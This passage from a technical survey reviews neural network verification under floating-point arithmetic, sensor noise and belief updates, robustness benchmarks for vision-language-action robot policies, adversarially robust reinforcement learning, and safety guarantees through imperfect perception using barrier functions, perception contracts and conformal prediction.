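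Jia and Rinard avoid the mismatch in Bak and Tran's proof by including the rounding in the deployed system. If the engineer runs the enumeration on the target computer, the result includes that computer's floating-point errors. The settings still have to match those used in deployment. Jia and Rinard processed their inputs in batches to save time, and Szász and colleagues' results show that batch size can affect the output.

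The method can't handle camera images because there are 2⁷⁸⁴ (about 10²³⁶) possible 28 × 28 images, even if every pixel is either black or white. A coarse grid can also make a policy less accurate. Checking each output separately doesn't prove that a whole flight is safe.

### What verification competitions check

VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, has helped set the field's standards since 2020. Each verifier receives a network as an ONNX file and a property written in the VNN-LIB language. Manino and colleagues state that the competing tools are supposed to analyse the network's real-valued behaviour. A "safe" verdict therefore applies to the real-valued function f and doesn't cover any particular program.

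The files also leave other details unspecified. Cordeiro and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that neither ONNX nor VNN-LIB had a formally defined meaning. ONNX's documentation described convolution, one of the most common operations in image networks, in one sentence with no mathematical definition. An ONNX working group had begun to design a stricter version for safety-related systems.

In 2026, Murray still listed many leading verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, as assuming real arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations. Szász and colleagues, however, consider the closely related method β-CROWN theoretically sound. According to both papers, these tools don't verify the deployed program.

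An "unsafe" verdict is easier to check than a "safe" one. The verifier usually supplies an input that violates the property, and an engineer can run the real program on that input, whereas no single run can confirm a "safe" verdict. When Manino and colleagues translated two sets of VNN-COMP networks into C, they reproduced the violation in 206 of 208 cases.

### How much this matters without an adversary

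Rounding seems to be a minor risk for an ordinary network in single precision. Murray's search found no refuted test images at the usual distances. The repaired check gives stronger evidence, because it proves that rounding can't change the decision for over 99% of the digit images that passed the original check. For CIFAR-10, it proves this for only about 71% of the images that passed, even with measurements, so the evidence for the rest comes from the search. Jia and Rinard found failures in unaltered networks, but only for images they had placed at the edge of what the verifier would accept.

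The risk is harder to judge at lower precision. When Murray ran the same networks in a 16-bit format, the false certificates appeared at distances between about 0.0004 and 0.009. These distances are still well below the usual test distances but thousands of times larger than those in single precision. Many chips multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in 32 bits, which should reduce the error. Murray leaves that arrangement to future work.

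Overflow occurs when a number is too large for its format, and it can cause failures without any adversary, as in the server crash during Bukhari and colleagues' tests. A proof in real arithmetic can't rule this out, because real numbers have no largest value. Manino and colleagues cite a more expensive case from conventional software, where an error in converting between number types destroyed a $370 million rocket. Checking for overflow is therefore worthwhile even if the engineer trusts the weights.

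The source of the weights matters most when a company uses a verifier to decide whether to accept someone else's network. The network could have a valid real-arithmetic proof and a high test score but still misbehave on the company's hardware. An engineer who trained the network has much less reason to worry about this, but should still test the exact file the robot will use, with the same precision, software and batch size.

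Even then, rounding may be a small part of the difference between two devices. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a study in which image-recognition accuracy differed by 6% when the comparison covered the whole pipeline, including camera noise and image processing. A verifier that starts from the finished image can't account for differences in that noise and processing, even if it handles the arithmetic carefully.

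## Noisy, shifted and missing observations

Observations can be wrong for reasons other than camera noise. Someone can knock a camera out of position, a loose cable can drop a frame, and an attacker can alter pixels. A method that handles one of these errors may not help with the others.

### Four kinds of sensor error

Consider a robot that approaches a wall using a distance sensor, which takes 50 readings a second.

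Random sensor noise scatters readings around the true distance, so averaging them reduces the error. If the errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 2 cm, the average of 25 readings has a standard deviation of 2/√25 = 0.4 cm. But those readings are 0.24 seconds old on average, so a robot moving toward the wall at 20 cm per second is almost 5 cm closer than the average indicates. To avoid this lag, the program must also account for the robot's motion when it averages.

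A bias is an error that stays the same from one reading to the next. If someone mounts the sensor 3 cm too far forward, every reading is 3 cm too short, so averaging doesn't help. Engineers correct this by calibrating the sensor. They measure a known distance, find the offset and subtract it from later readings.

A missing reading can't be averaged or corrected. If the wall is glass and the sensor gets no echo, the robot has to estimate the distance from its last reading and its own motion, or use another sensor. The software also has to record the reading as missing, because if it fills the gap with a zero, the robot will act as if it were touching the wall.

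Sometimes the engineer knows only the largest possible error, say 5 cm. If the sensor reads 100 cm, the policy's action must then be safe at every distance from 95 to 105 cm. This worst-case approach is useful for guaranteeing safety and handling deliberate attacks, but it makes the robot stop early even when the error is tiny, as it often is.

### Belief states and memory

The standard way to combine past readings is to update a belief, the agent's probability for each possible state, in two stages. After an action a, the agent predicts how the world may have changed:

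b⁻(s′) = Σₛ p(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

After an observation o, it gives more weight to the states that were likely to produce o:

b(s′) = p(o | s′) · b⁻(s′) / Σ_z p(o | z) · b⁻(z)

Suppose a robot is carrying a cup. In each step there is a 2% chance that the cup slips out, and a dropped cup stays dropped. A contact sensor reports "empty" 80% of the time when the gripper is empty, but also 10% of the time when it is holding the cup. The robot starts out 95% sure that it has the cup:

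| Step | Reading | Belief in "holding" before the reading | After the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "empty" | 93% | 63% |
| 2 | none | 62% | 62% |
| 3 | "empty" | 60% | 16% |

A policy that used only the newest reading would go back for the cup after step 1, when the robot is probably still holding it. If the third reading had been "holding", the belief would have risen to 87%. The missing reading in step 2 needs no special treatment, because the agent makes the prediction and skips the correction.

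The calculation assumes that the sensor's errors are independent. If the sensor is broken and always reports "empty", the robot's belief that it is holding the cup falls to 16% at step 3 and 2% at step 4, even though the cup is still in the gripper. Remembering more readings then makes the robot more confident in the wrong answer. The designer can guard against this by adding "the sensor is broken" to the list of possible states, but the robot needs other evidence, such as a camera image, to tell a broken sensor from an empty gripper.

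Exact beliefs are impractical to compute from camera images, so a learned policy usually receives some of its past observations and learns its own way of combining them. *SimpleMemVLA* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a robot model that receives a long stretch of its own past video. The model is designed for tasks that require remembering something no longer in view, such as where the robot put a hidden object. As with the corridor robot, a policy that uses only the current observation can't choose correctly in these tasks.

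On RoboMME, a set of simulated memory tasks, the model succeeded in 88.3% of trials. Three alternatives that Yin and colleagues built on the same underlying model retrieve selected moments, compress the past or keep a running summary. The best reached 31.5%. Their explanation is that such methods must select what to keep before it is clear what a later decision will need. The model seems to use specific past events, since masking one completed pick-and-place from the video lowered its count of completed moves by exactly one.

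Because long memory takes time to process, the model needs 0.68 seconds to make a decision, or 34 control periods at 50 Hz, even though it processes most of the video while the robot is still moving. On a real two-armed robot, the model succeeded in 58.3% and 70.0% of trials on two tasks where the evidence disappeared before the robot acted. These experiments concern missing information, so little can be concluded from them about whether a long video history also helps with noisy images.

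### How much image noise hurts

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten VLAs on the simulated LIBERO tasks under seven kinds of change. One of these, "sensor noise", distorts the camera images with effects such as jitter and blur. Another changes the position and lens of the fixed camera that overlooks the scene. These are the success rates for six of the models:

| Model | Standard LIBERO | Sensor noise | Changed camera view |
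|---|---|---|---|
| π0-fast | 85.5% | 75.8% | 66.4% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 79.4% | 15.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 76.7% | 59.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, fixed camera only | 95.3% | 51.4% | 16.8% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 25.3% | 4.3% |
| Nora | 87.9% | 17.6% | 4.0% |

A policy's score under standard conditions poorly predicts its score with noise. π0 and UniVLA differ by one point on standard LIBERO but by 54 points with noise.

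A second camera on the robot's wrist explains part of the difference. OpenVLA-OFT lost 20 points to noise with both cameras but 44 with only the fixed one. When Fei and colleagues replaced the fixed camera's image with a black frame, three models that also had a wrist camera still succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials. With both images black, success fell almost to zero. But π0, which also has a wrist camera, did badly when the fixed camera's view changed.

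Newer models do better on these tests, though not consistently. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, report scores of 55% to 81% for their main systems on a sample of 1,506 LIBERO-Plus tasks, each run once. FastWAM scored 97.0% on standard LIBERO and 55.3% on LIBERO-Plus, while ImageWAM scored lower on the standard tasks (92.9%) and higher on the changed ones (65.3%). With the same data and policy architectures, training the models to predict features of future camera frames instead of generating the frames raised the LIBERO-Plus scores to 64.5% for FastWAM and 80.0% for ImageWAM. These gains are far larger than the sampling error of about one point, but the scores combine all seven kinds of change, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from handling noise better.

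"Noise" itself covers very different kinds of damage. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, tested seven VLAs with 22 separate faults, each at three strengths. The table gives success rates at the mildest and strongest settings:

| Fault | π0.5 | OpenVLA-OFT | TBD-VLA | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 92.5% | 95.5% | 79% |
| Random pixel noise | 74% → 70% | 64.5% → 56% | 65.5% → 66% | 57% → 35% |
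| Motion blur | 65% → 0.5% | 56% → 2% | 65.5% → 64.5% | 4% → 1% |
| Part of the image covered | 62% → 21.5% | 41.5% → 7.5% | 52% → 19% | 28% → 8% |

Stronger pixel noise made little difference to π0.5, probably because the network combines many neighbouring pixels, so independent errors largely cancel. Blur and covered areas remove information that averaging cannot restore, but TBD-VLA still tolerated motion blur that made π0.5 fail almost completely.

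The drops from the fault-free scores are harder to interpret. Every fault lowered π0.5's score by at least 20 points even at its mildest setting, including JPEG compression at a quality of 90, which is barely visible. Such different faults are unlikely to all do so much harm when they are so weak. Something else the faulty runs have in common may have lowered their scores, although Chen and colleagues don't identify a cause. Comparing mild and strong settings is therefore safer than comparing either with the fault-free score.

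### Changes to the robot's physical setup

A robot's setup also drifts after its developers have recorded the training data. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the LIBERO tasks fixed and changed only the robot's hardware and setup, in eleven ways and at five levels of severity. They tested nine VLAs in 881,500 episodes. In their summary, they report success rates of 93% to 98% on the standard tasks, but their measurements range from 84% to 98%.

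For the eight models they tested on all four groups of tasks, average success was 93.2% with the normal setup. It fell to 91.4% at the lowest severity, then to 84.5%, 76.7%, 59.1% and 50.9%. The damage depended heavily on what had changed. These are some of the results at the middle severity:

| Change | Size | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed camera remounted elsewhere | 20° around the workspace | 44.8% |
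| Fixed camera twisted in place | 10° | 59.6% |
| Robot's base moved | 5 cm and 10° | 69.2% |
| Commands rotated by miscalibration | 10° | 75.2% |
| Commands too strong or too weak | 20% | 90.8% |
| Noise in the reported hand position | 10 mm and 2° | 93.1% |

In about 5% of the camera episodes, an object the task required never appeared in the moved camera's view. These episodes are too few to explain the losses.

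Miscalibration rotates every command, so the arm moves in a slightly wrong direction even though the camera image is correct. Most of the models output relative movements, such as "2 cm to the left", but X-VLA outputs the position the hand should reach. Miscalibration lowered X-VLA's success rate only from 97.6% to 96.8%, averaged over all five severities.

A fixed target might help because the controller can correct its earlier errors by aiming at the target again. For example, if the target is 10 cm away and the movement is rotated by 10°, the hand ends up 1.7 cm from the target. When the controller aims again, the same 10° error leaves the hand only 0.3 cm away. A policy that plans a series of relative movements in advance has no such target, so its errors can add up. Cui and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis, because X-VLA also differs from the other models in its training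 data and chunk length. X-VLA was also among the worst models when the fixed camera moved.

Running the control loop at the wrong rate reduced success even more. The models learned to control the robot at 20 Hz, and their average success fell to 15.3% at 5 Hz. At 20 Hz, the arm completes only about 17% of each commanded movement before the next command arrives, so a policy learns to command large movements. At 5 Hz, the arm has time to complete about 64%. When Cui and colleagues replayed one recorded sequence of eight actions at both rates, the hand travelled 4.8 cm at 20 Hz and 17.4 cm at 5 Hz.

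More frequent observations recovered much of the lost performance. In a smaller follow-up test, OpenVLA-OFT kept only 10% of its normal success rate at 5 Hz. Giving it four times as long to finish raised this to 21%, while letting it take a new image after every two actions instead of every eight raised it to 80%.

### What training on varied images can fix

LIBERO-RIG includes a direct test of training for visual robustness. OFT-Plus has the same architecture as OpenVLA-OFT, but its developers trained it further on the kinds of variation in LIBERO-Plus. These are average success rates over all five severities:

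| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | OFT-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed camera remounted | 59.0% | 78.7% |
| Fixed camera twisted | 70.1% | 86.7% |
| Wrist camera twisted and shifted | 73.0% | 72.3% |
| Commands rotated by miscalibration | 67.3% | 66.3% |
| Wrong control rate | 66.1% | 65.3% |

The extra training helped only with the fixed camera, whose view it had varied, and didn't carry over even to the wrist camera. Calibration and timing faults leave the image unchanged, so a policy learns nothing about them from varied images. A policy with memory could in principle detect these faults by comparing the movements it commanded with those it then saw, but this test doesn't cover that.

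Cui and colleagues also tried to make a model more robust by training it on demonstrations replayed with randomly changed camera setups. The resulting model handled camera changes better on two groups of short tasks, but faults that don't affect the image remained as harmful as before. It also became worse at long tasks with the normal setup. Overall, it kept 76% of its normal performance under faults, compared with 79% for the original model.

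### Conflicting results on position reports

Most VLAs also receive a numerical report of the hand's position. In LIBERO-RIG, adding noise to this report barely affected success rates. With errors of about 5 cm and 8°, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 94.7% of episodes and π0.5 in 96.8%. In LIBERO-MOR, errors of about 5 cm and 15° reduced the same two models' success rates to 11.5% and 31%, and even errors of 1 cm and 5° reduced OpenVLA-OFT's to 52%.

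The rotation errors differ, but probably not by enough to explain such a gap. A follow-up test in LIBERO-RIG suggests that the gap could depend on whether the noise reaches the controller that moves the arm. With 2 cm of noise, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 96% of episodes when the noise reached only the policy, but in 47% when it reached the controller. LIBERO-MOR's results would make sense if its noise also affected the controller, but Chen and colleagues describe it as a change to the policy's input. The two benchmarks also let the models carry out different numbers of actions between observations. Someone would have to run both kinds of noise in the same software to settle this.

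On a real robot, a faulty joint sensor would mislead both the policy and the controller, so LIBERO-RIG's main test understates that fault, as Cui and colleagues acknowledge. The test's position noise also varies randomly from step to step. A constant offset might do more harm, because the policy can't average it out.

A stable score can also mean that a model doesn't use the faulty input. Position noise had no effect on NORA and MolmoAct because their software never passes the position to the network. X-VLA uses the position to set its targets, and its score fell from 97.6% to 77.7% at the highest severity. When Fei and colleagues removed the written instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one group of tasks, which suggests that it was largely ignoring the instruction there.

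A model that ignores an input is protected from faults in it, but can't use that input when another sensor fails. In LIBERO-MOR, π0.5 did equally well whether the position report was missing 10% of the time or always, while TBD-VLA's success rate fell from 68% to 0.5% between those settings. The more severe settings replaced missing values with zeros, which a network can easily treat as a real position.

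### Several faults at once

LIBERO-RIG and LIBERO-MOR each apply one fault per episode. This makes it clear which fault caused a failure, but after a year of use, a robot may have a slightly twisted camera, worn gripper pads and a small calibration error all at once.

At LIBERO-RIG's lowest severity, a single fault lowers success only slightly, to an average of 98.1% of its normal rate. If ten such faults occurred together and their effects were independent, success would fall to about 83% of its normal rate (0.981¹⁰), which would lower the average from 93% to 77%.

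The effects of two faults may well not be independent. A policy can correct a badly aimed movement if the camera shows where the hand went, but not if the camera has moved too. Fei and colleagues propose measuring this dependence by the covariance between the two faults among successful trials. Suppose a model normally succeeds in 90% of trials, and in 60% with either fault alone. Each fault cuts successes to two thirds, so if the effects were independent, the model would succeed in 40% of trials with both. The covariance is zero at that rate and negative if the actual rate is lower.

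Simulated tests with a single fixed fault also leave out errors that grow during a task, such as a sensor that drifts as it warms up. LIBERO's objects stay still until the robot moves them, which makes old or missing images less harmful than they would be around moving people or vehicles. Cui and colleagues left delayed commands out of their scores for this reason. In a pilot test, a delay of 400 ms reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success from 97% to 1%, but software could fix the problem by waiting for the arm to settle before planning again, which works only if nothing else moves during the wait.

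### The worst observation within a limit

A policy may do well on every error sampled in a benchmark but fail on one that nobody tried. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defines a decision problem for this case, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. It extends an ordinary Markov decision process with a set B(s) of every state the agent might observe when the true state is s. An adversary ν chooses the observed state ν(s) from this set. The policy then chooses its action from π(a | ν(s)), but the world continues from s. For example, an error in a car's GPS reading changes how the car steers, but the car still moves from its true position.

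A POMDP doesn't describe this problem directly, because it requires a probability for each observation, and the adversary may choose any observation in B(s). For a fixed policy, though, an algorithm can still compute the worst-case value of each state. It repeatedly applies

V(s) ← min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

until the values stop changing.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on the loss. Let V be the policy's value with correct observations and V_worst its value with the worst ones. Then

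max over s of [V(s) − V_worst(s)] ≤ α · max over s and ŝ in B(s) of D(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ))

α = 2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R_max

R_max is the largest possible absolute value of the reward. D is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of actions. If a policy brakes with probability 0.9 at s and 0.8 at ŝ, and otherwise continues, D is 0.1. The loss is therefore small if no allowed error changes the policy's action probabilities much.

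The limit is too loose to be a practical guarantee. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is about 19,800, but no policy can lose more than 100 in total. The formula is therefore informative only if D stays below about 0.005 everywhere. For a policy that always picks a single action, D is 0 or 1, so the limit is useless if an error changes the action in even one state. The formula is still useful to designers because it identifies D as the quantity to reduce during training.

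### Why the best policy may need memory

An ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that depends only on the current state and never chooses at random. Zhang and colleagues show that neither property is guaranteed when an adversary controls the observations. In one of their examples, which has three states, the policy that would be best without the adversary earns nothing because the adversary can always make it choose the wrong action, while a policy that acts at random still earns some reward. Some problems have no single best policy among those that use only the current observation, because improving the worst-case result in one state worsens it in another.

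Memory can help because past observations and actions limit where the agent could be. If a robot was certainly in cell 4 and has moved one cell right, a reading that places it in cell 7 must be wrong. In a follow-up paper, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) prove that once the adversary's strategy is fixed, the agent faces an ordinary POMDP, where the best policy generally depends on history.

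One example is a small grid with a goal and several traps, where an adversary could make the agent believe it was in a neighbouring cell. A policy that was perfect without the adversary repeatedly walked into a trap when the adversary was present. The policy was an exact table, so the failure didn't come from a badly trained neural network. A POMDP solver then found a policy with eight memory states that earned almost the full reward against the same adversary.

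### Smoother policies and learned adversaries

The bound suggests training a policy to act similarly on all observations that an error could confuse. This is smoothness regularisation. For a policy that draws its actions from a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and covariance Σ, Zhang and colleagues add this penalty to the usual training objective:

penalty = ½ · sum over s of max over ŝ in B(s) of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))

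Finding the ŝ that changes the action most is the difficult part. One method searches for it with noisy gradient steps. Another, convex relaxation, replaces the network with a simpler one that gives an upper limit on the change.

The experiments combined the method with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, on simulated walking robots. On the humanoid, ordinary PPO scored 5,271 with correct observations and 884 under the strongest attack. With the smoothness penalty, PPO scored 6,624 with correct observations and 6,074 under the strongest attack. Simply training PPO on attacked observations did not work, as the humanoid scored only 234 even without an attack.

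The 2021 study added stronger attacks by training the adversary. When the robot's policy is fixed, the adversary's task is a Markov decision process in which it earns the negative of the robot's reward, so a standard learning algorithm can train it without access to the policy's weights. On a four-legged robot called Ant, earlier attacks made the robot stop, while the learned one made it run backwards. A smooth policy for a two-legged walker scored at least 3,668 under the earlier attacks but 2,908 under the learned one. A policy that scores well under known attacks may therefore score worse under a new one.

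Zhang and colleagues then used such adversaries in training. They alternated between improving the adversary against the current policy and improving the policy against the current adversary. The best version combined this with the smoothness penalty and an LSTM, a network that updates a memory at every step. The pairs below are scores with correct observations and under the strongest attack:

| Robot | Ordinary PPO | Smoothness penalty | Adversary, memory and smoothness |
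|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 / 636 | 3,705 / 1,076 | 3,291 / 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 / 1,086 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,842 / 3,239 |
| Ant | 5,687 / −872 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 5,359 / 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 / −660 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

On correct observations, the smoothness penalty halved HalfCheetah's score but slightly raised Hopper's, while the combined method lowered HalfCheetah's score by 13%. The combined method scored highest under attack on all four robots. Memory alone didn't provide this protection. An LSTM trained without an adversary scored −513 on Ant and −886 on HalfCheetah under attack, presumably because it hadn't been trained to discount false observations.

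### Certificates for policies

Convex relaxation can also prove that no allowed error will change a particular action. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Atari games, allowing each pixel to change by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image. In Pong, changes this small cut a standard agent's score from a perfect 21 to −21, the worst possible. Another agent, trained with a smoothness penalty that used gradient search to find the worst images, still scored 21, but the verifier could not certify any of its actions. An agent can therefore withstand an attack without being provably robust, and a network generally has to be trained with the proof method in mind before the method can certify many of its actions.

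Randomised smoothing obtains a guarantee by adding noise on purpose. In every step, the program adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to the observation. The engineer runs many episodes this way and measures the success rate p. An adversary may then shift the observations, as long as the squares of all its shifts in an episode add up to at most B². The success rate remains at least

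Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The guarantee works because the added noise hides small shifts. It doesn't depend on how the network works internally, so it applies to networks far too large for a conventional verifier.

Suppose p is 95%, σ is 0.2, and the adversary shifts every observation by 0.02. Over 25 steps, B is 0.1 and the guaranteed success rate is 87%. The rate falls to 74% over 100 steps and 6% over 1,000. The guarantee is weaker still for camera images, because changing every value in a 224 × 224 colour image by 1/255 shifts a single frame by about 1.5. If σ is 0.05, that shift is about 30 times σ, and the guaranteed success rate is practically zero.

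More noise would strengthen the guarantee, but the policy has to work with that noise all the time. In LIBERO-MOR, UniVLA's success rate fell from 57% to 35% as the standard deviation of the pixel noise rose from 0.01 to 0.05. A policy like this would lose much of its success even without an attack.

### Worst-case training and ordinary noise

Most robots face imperfect sensors more often than attackers, so it matters whether worst-case training also helps with random errors. Zhang and colleagues' 2021 study includes a test with uniform random noise of the same maximum size as the attacks. Each cell gives the score with correct observations and then with noise:

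| Robot | Ordinary PPO | Smoothness penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 → 2,101 | 3,705 → 2,710 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 → 3,007 | 4,487 → 4,867 |
| Ant | 5,687 → 5,261 | 4,292 → 4,986 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 → 5,486 | 3,632 → 3,619 |

The smoother policy was better under noise on Hopper and Walker2d, slightly worse on Ant and much worse on HalfCheetah. Two of its scores rose with added noise, which suggests that differences of a few hundred points may be due to chance. In the 2020 study, smoothness also helped the humanoid under random noise, with a score of 6,614 compared with 5,648 for ordinary PPO.

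On HalfCheetah, the smooth policy had almost no implementability gap from noise, while the ordinary policy lost 23% of its score. The ordinary policy still scored far higher, because the smoothness penalty had already lowered the smooth policy's score by more than noise lowered the ordinary policy's.

Worst-case training should prepare a policy for small biases better than training with random noise does, because an adversary can choose a constant offset within the allowed limit. These experiments didn't test such biases separately. Worst-case training doesn't prepare a policy for missing data or for a camera that has moved further than B(s) allows.

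It is also unclear how well the method would transfer to large robot models. Zhang and colleagues' walking robots receive between 11 and 376 numbers per observation, while a VLA receives images and has billions of parameters. Searching for the worst image at every training step would take several extra passes through such a network. OFT-Plus and the training experiment by Cui and colleagues used sampled variations instead, and the trained models improved mainly on the kinds of error that had been sampled.

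## Safety guarantees through an imperfect perception module

The certificates for image-based policies described so far cover small changes to an image the policy has already received. A proof that a whole drive is safe would have to cover every image the camera could take in every state the vehicle could reach. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) gives two reasons why such proofs are rare. There is no established way to describe mathematically the set of real images a system might encounter, and images have far more dimensions than the states that verifiers usually handle.

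### Replacing the image with an error

One option is to replace the camera with a generative network and verify that network together with the controller. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues followed earlier work in doing this for an aircraft that uses a wing-mounted camera to follow the centre line of a taxiway. The generative network produces an image from the aircraft's sideways position and heading, plus two numbers that represent other variation in the scene, so the combined network has only four inputs. Even so, the earlier researchers had to shrink the images from 200 × 360 colour pixels to 8 × 16 grey ones. The proof covers only images that the generative network can produce, and real glare or rain may look different.

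The more common substitute leaves images out altogether. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, write the output of the perception module as

y = g(x) + v

where x is the true state, g(x) is the quantity the controller needs, such as a car's position in its lane, and v is the perception error. The engineer proves that the controller is safe for every v up to some bound b, then uses data to show that the errors stay below b. Worst-case training also assumes a limit on the error, but here the engineer has to justify the limit.

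The bound also has to include delay. An engineer who compares each estimate with the car's position when the camera took the image will miss the distance the car has moved since.

### Adding a margin to the safety condition

A control barrier function h(x) is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. The controller must keep h from falling too fast:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x))

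Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, so h can't fall further once it reaches zero. Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 m from a wall. Let x be its distance in metres, h = x − 0.5 and α(h) = h. If the robot drives towards the wall at speed u, h falls at the rate u, so the condition becomes u ≤ x − 0.5. The robot may drive at up to 1.5 m/s when it is 2 m away, and it must stop at 0.5 m.

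If the camera overestimates the distance, this rule lets the robot drive too fast. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, add a margin for the error. Let A(x) be the rate at which h changes without any action, and B(x)·u the change that action u causes. The condition is then

A(x̂) + B(x̂)·u − ε · (L_A + L_α + L_B · ‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂))

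where x̂ is the estimated state and ε is the largest possible error for the current measurement. L_A, L_B and L_α are the Lipschitz constants of A(x), B(x) and α(h(x)), so multiplying each by ε gives the most that an error in the estimate can change that quantity.

For the robot near the wall, A is 0 and B is −1 everywhere, so L_A and L_B are zero, while L_α is 1. The condition becomes u ≤ x̂ − 0.5 − ε. With an estimated distance of 2 m and an error of up to 0.1 m, the robot may drive at up to 1.4 m/s. The ordinary rule sets the same limit at 1.9 m, the closest the robot could be to the wall.

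The term with ‖u‖ applies when the effect of an action depends on the state. A stronger action then has a more uncertain effect, so the condition requires a larger margin. If ε · L_B is larger than the size of B(x̂), no action is guaranteed to help, and the machine has to be safe without one.

In operation, a program picks, from the actions that satisfy the condition, the one closest to the original policy's choice. If no action satisfies it, engineers often let the program violate the condition at a penalty, and the proof no longer applies. Dean and colleagues' theorem also assumes that the measurement has no random noise and that a single measurement determines the full state. A single camera image doesn't meet the second assumption if the controller needs to know the robot's speed.

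### Perception contracts

A perception contract specifies which outputs the perception module may give in each state. In Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, the contract M assigns a set of permitted outputs M(x) to each true state x. It has to meet two conditions for a set R of safe states:

- Conformance: in every state in R, and in every environment the designer has listed (such as types of weather), the module's output is in M(x).
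- Correctness: from every state in R, the controller keeps the system in R whichever output in M(x) it receives.

Suppose a car must stay within 0.5 m of the centre of its lane, and at each step its controller removes half of the measured offset y = x + v:

x′ = x − 0.5y = 0.5x − 0.5v

If x and v are both between −0.5 and 0.5 m, so is x′. The contract can therefore permit errors of up to 0.5 m. An engineer can prove this without any images, but needs data to find out whether the network's errors stay within 0.5 m in fog.

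A car can't check its contract on the road because it doesn't know its true state. Miao and colleagues therefore work backwards from the module's output to the set of states that could have produced it. They pick the riskiest of these states that is still in R, and the controller acts as if the car were in that state. If the camera reports a car 30 m ahead but the real distance could be from 22 to 35 m, the controller acts as if it were 22 m.

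The method is safe if the true state is in the set and any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. The second requirement can fail when two dangers require opposite actions. For example, braking for a car that might be 22 m ahead is not obviously cautious if another car is close behind.

Miao and colleagues tested the method in the CARLA driving simulator on a car that follows its lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead. They combined three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three steering methods into 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With the real perception networks, it was safe only in the nine scenarios with clear weather. The correction kept those nine safe and rescued 33 of the other 45:

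| Steering method | Unsafe without correction | Made safe by correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley | 15 | 12 |
| Kinematic | 15 | 15 |

Safety cost little time. The corrected runs took 2.8% longer on average than runs with perfect perception.

Miao and colleagues traced all 12 remaining failures to moments when the true state was outside the calculated set. They had trained a neural network on about 5,000 examples to produce these sets, and on test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. At that rate, a run with 100 observations would include about nine misses, so some successful runs probably had misses too, and the theorem doesn't cover those runs. The kinematic steering method had no failures in the same weather and on the same roads, which also suggests that a controller can be safe in practice when the contract fails.

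### Carrying the error forward in time

Closed-loop reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the system could be in after one step, then uses that set to compute the set for the following step. The system is safe for the period analysed if none of these sets contains an unsafe state.

In the lane example, if the car is at most r from the centre and the error is at most b, then after one step the car is at most 0.5r + 0.5b from the centre. Starting from r = 40 cm with b = 10 cm, this bound falls to 25 cm, then 17.5 cm, then 13.75 cm, and approaches 10 cm. With b = 60 cm, it rises to 50, 55 and 57.5 cm, so from the second step on, the analysis can't guarantee that the car stays within its 50 cm limit.

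For most real systems, the exact set is too complicated to compute. The verifier encloses it in a simpler shape that is slightly too large, and the excess carries over into every later step. Controllers that act more often go through more steps, so they can be harder to verify, even though they usually perform better. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues cite a study of the taxiing aircraft in which raising the control rate reduced the area that the verifier could prove safe. Their own method treats the controller as acting continuously. In each small region of states, it replaces the network with a linear formula plus an allowance for how far the network can differ from it.

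### Where the bound comes from

All three methods need a number for the largest error. If the error changes slowly with the state, an engineer can measure it at closely spaced states and add a margin for the states in between. But sampling ten positions along each of six dimensions takes a million measurements. The approach also assumes that the same state always produces the same error.

Conformal prediction needs fewer measurements, but its bound holds only with a chosen probability. Suppose an engineer has perception errors from 99 independent runs and wants a bound that the next error has a 95% chance of staying within. The method sorts the errors and uses the 95th smallest as the bound. If the next error comes from the same source, it is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined order, and in 95 of them it is no larger than the bound. This is true however the network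 works and whatever the shape of the error distribution.

Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, give the general rule. With K calibration errors and a permitted failure probability δ, the bound is the error in position

⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. If this position is greater than K, there is no finite bound, so the engineer needs at least (1 − δ)/δ errors. For 95% coverage, that is 19.

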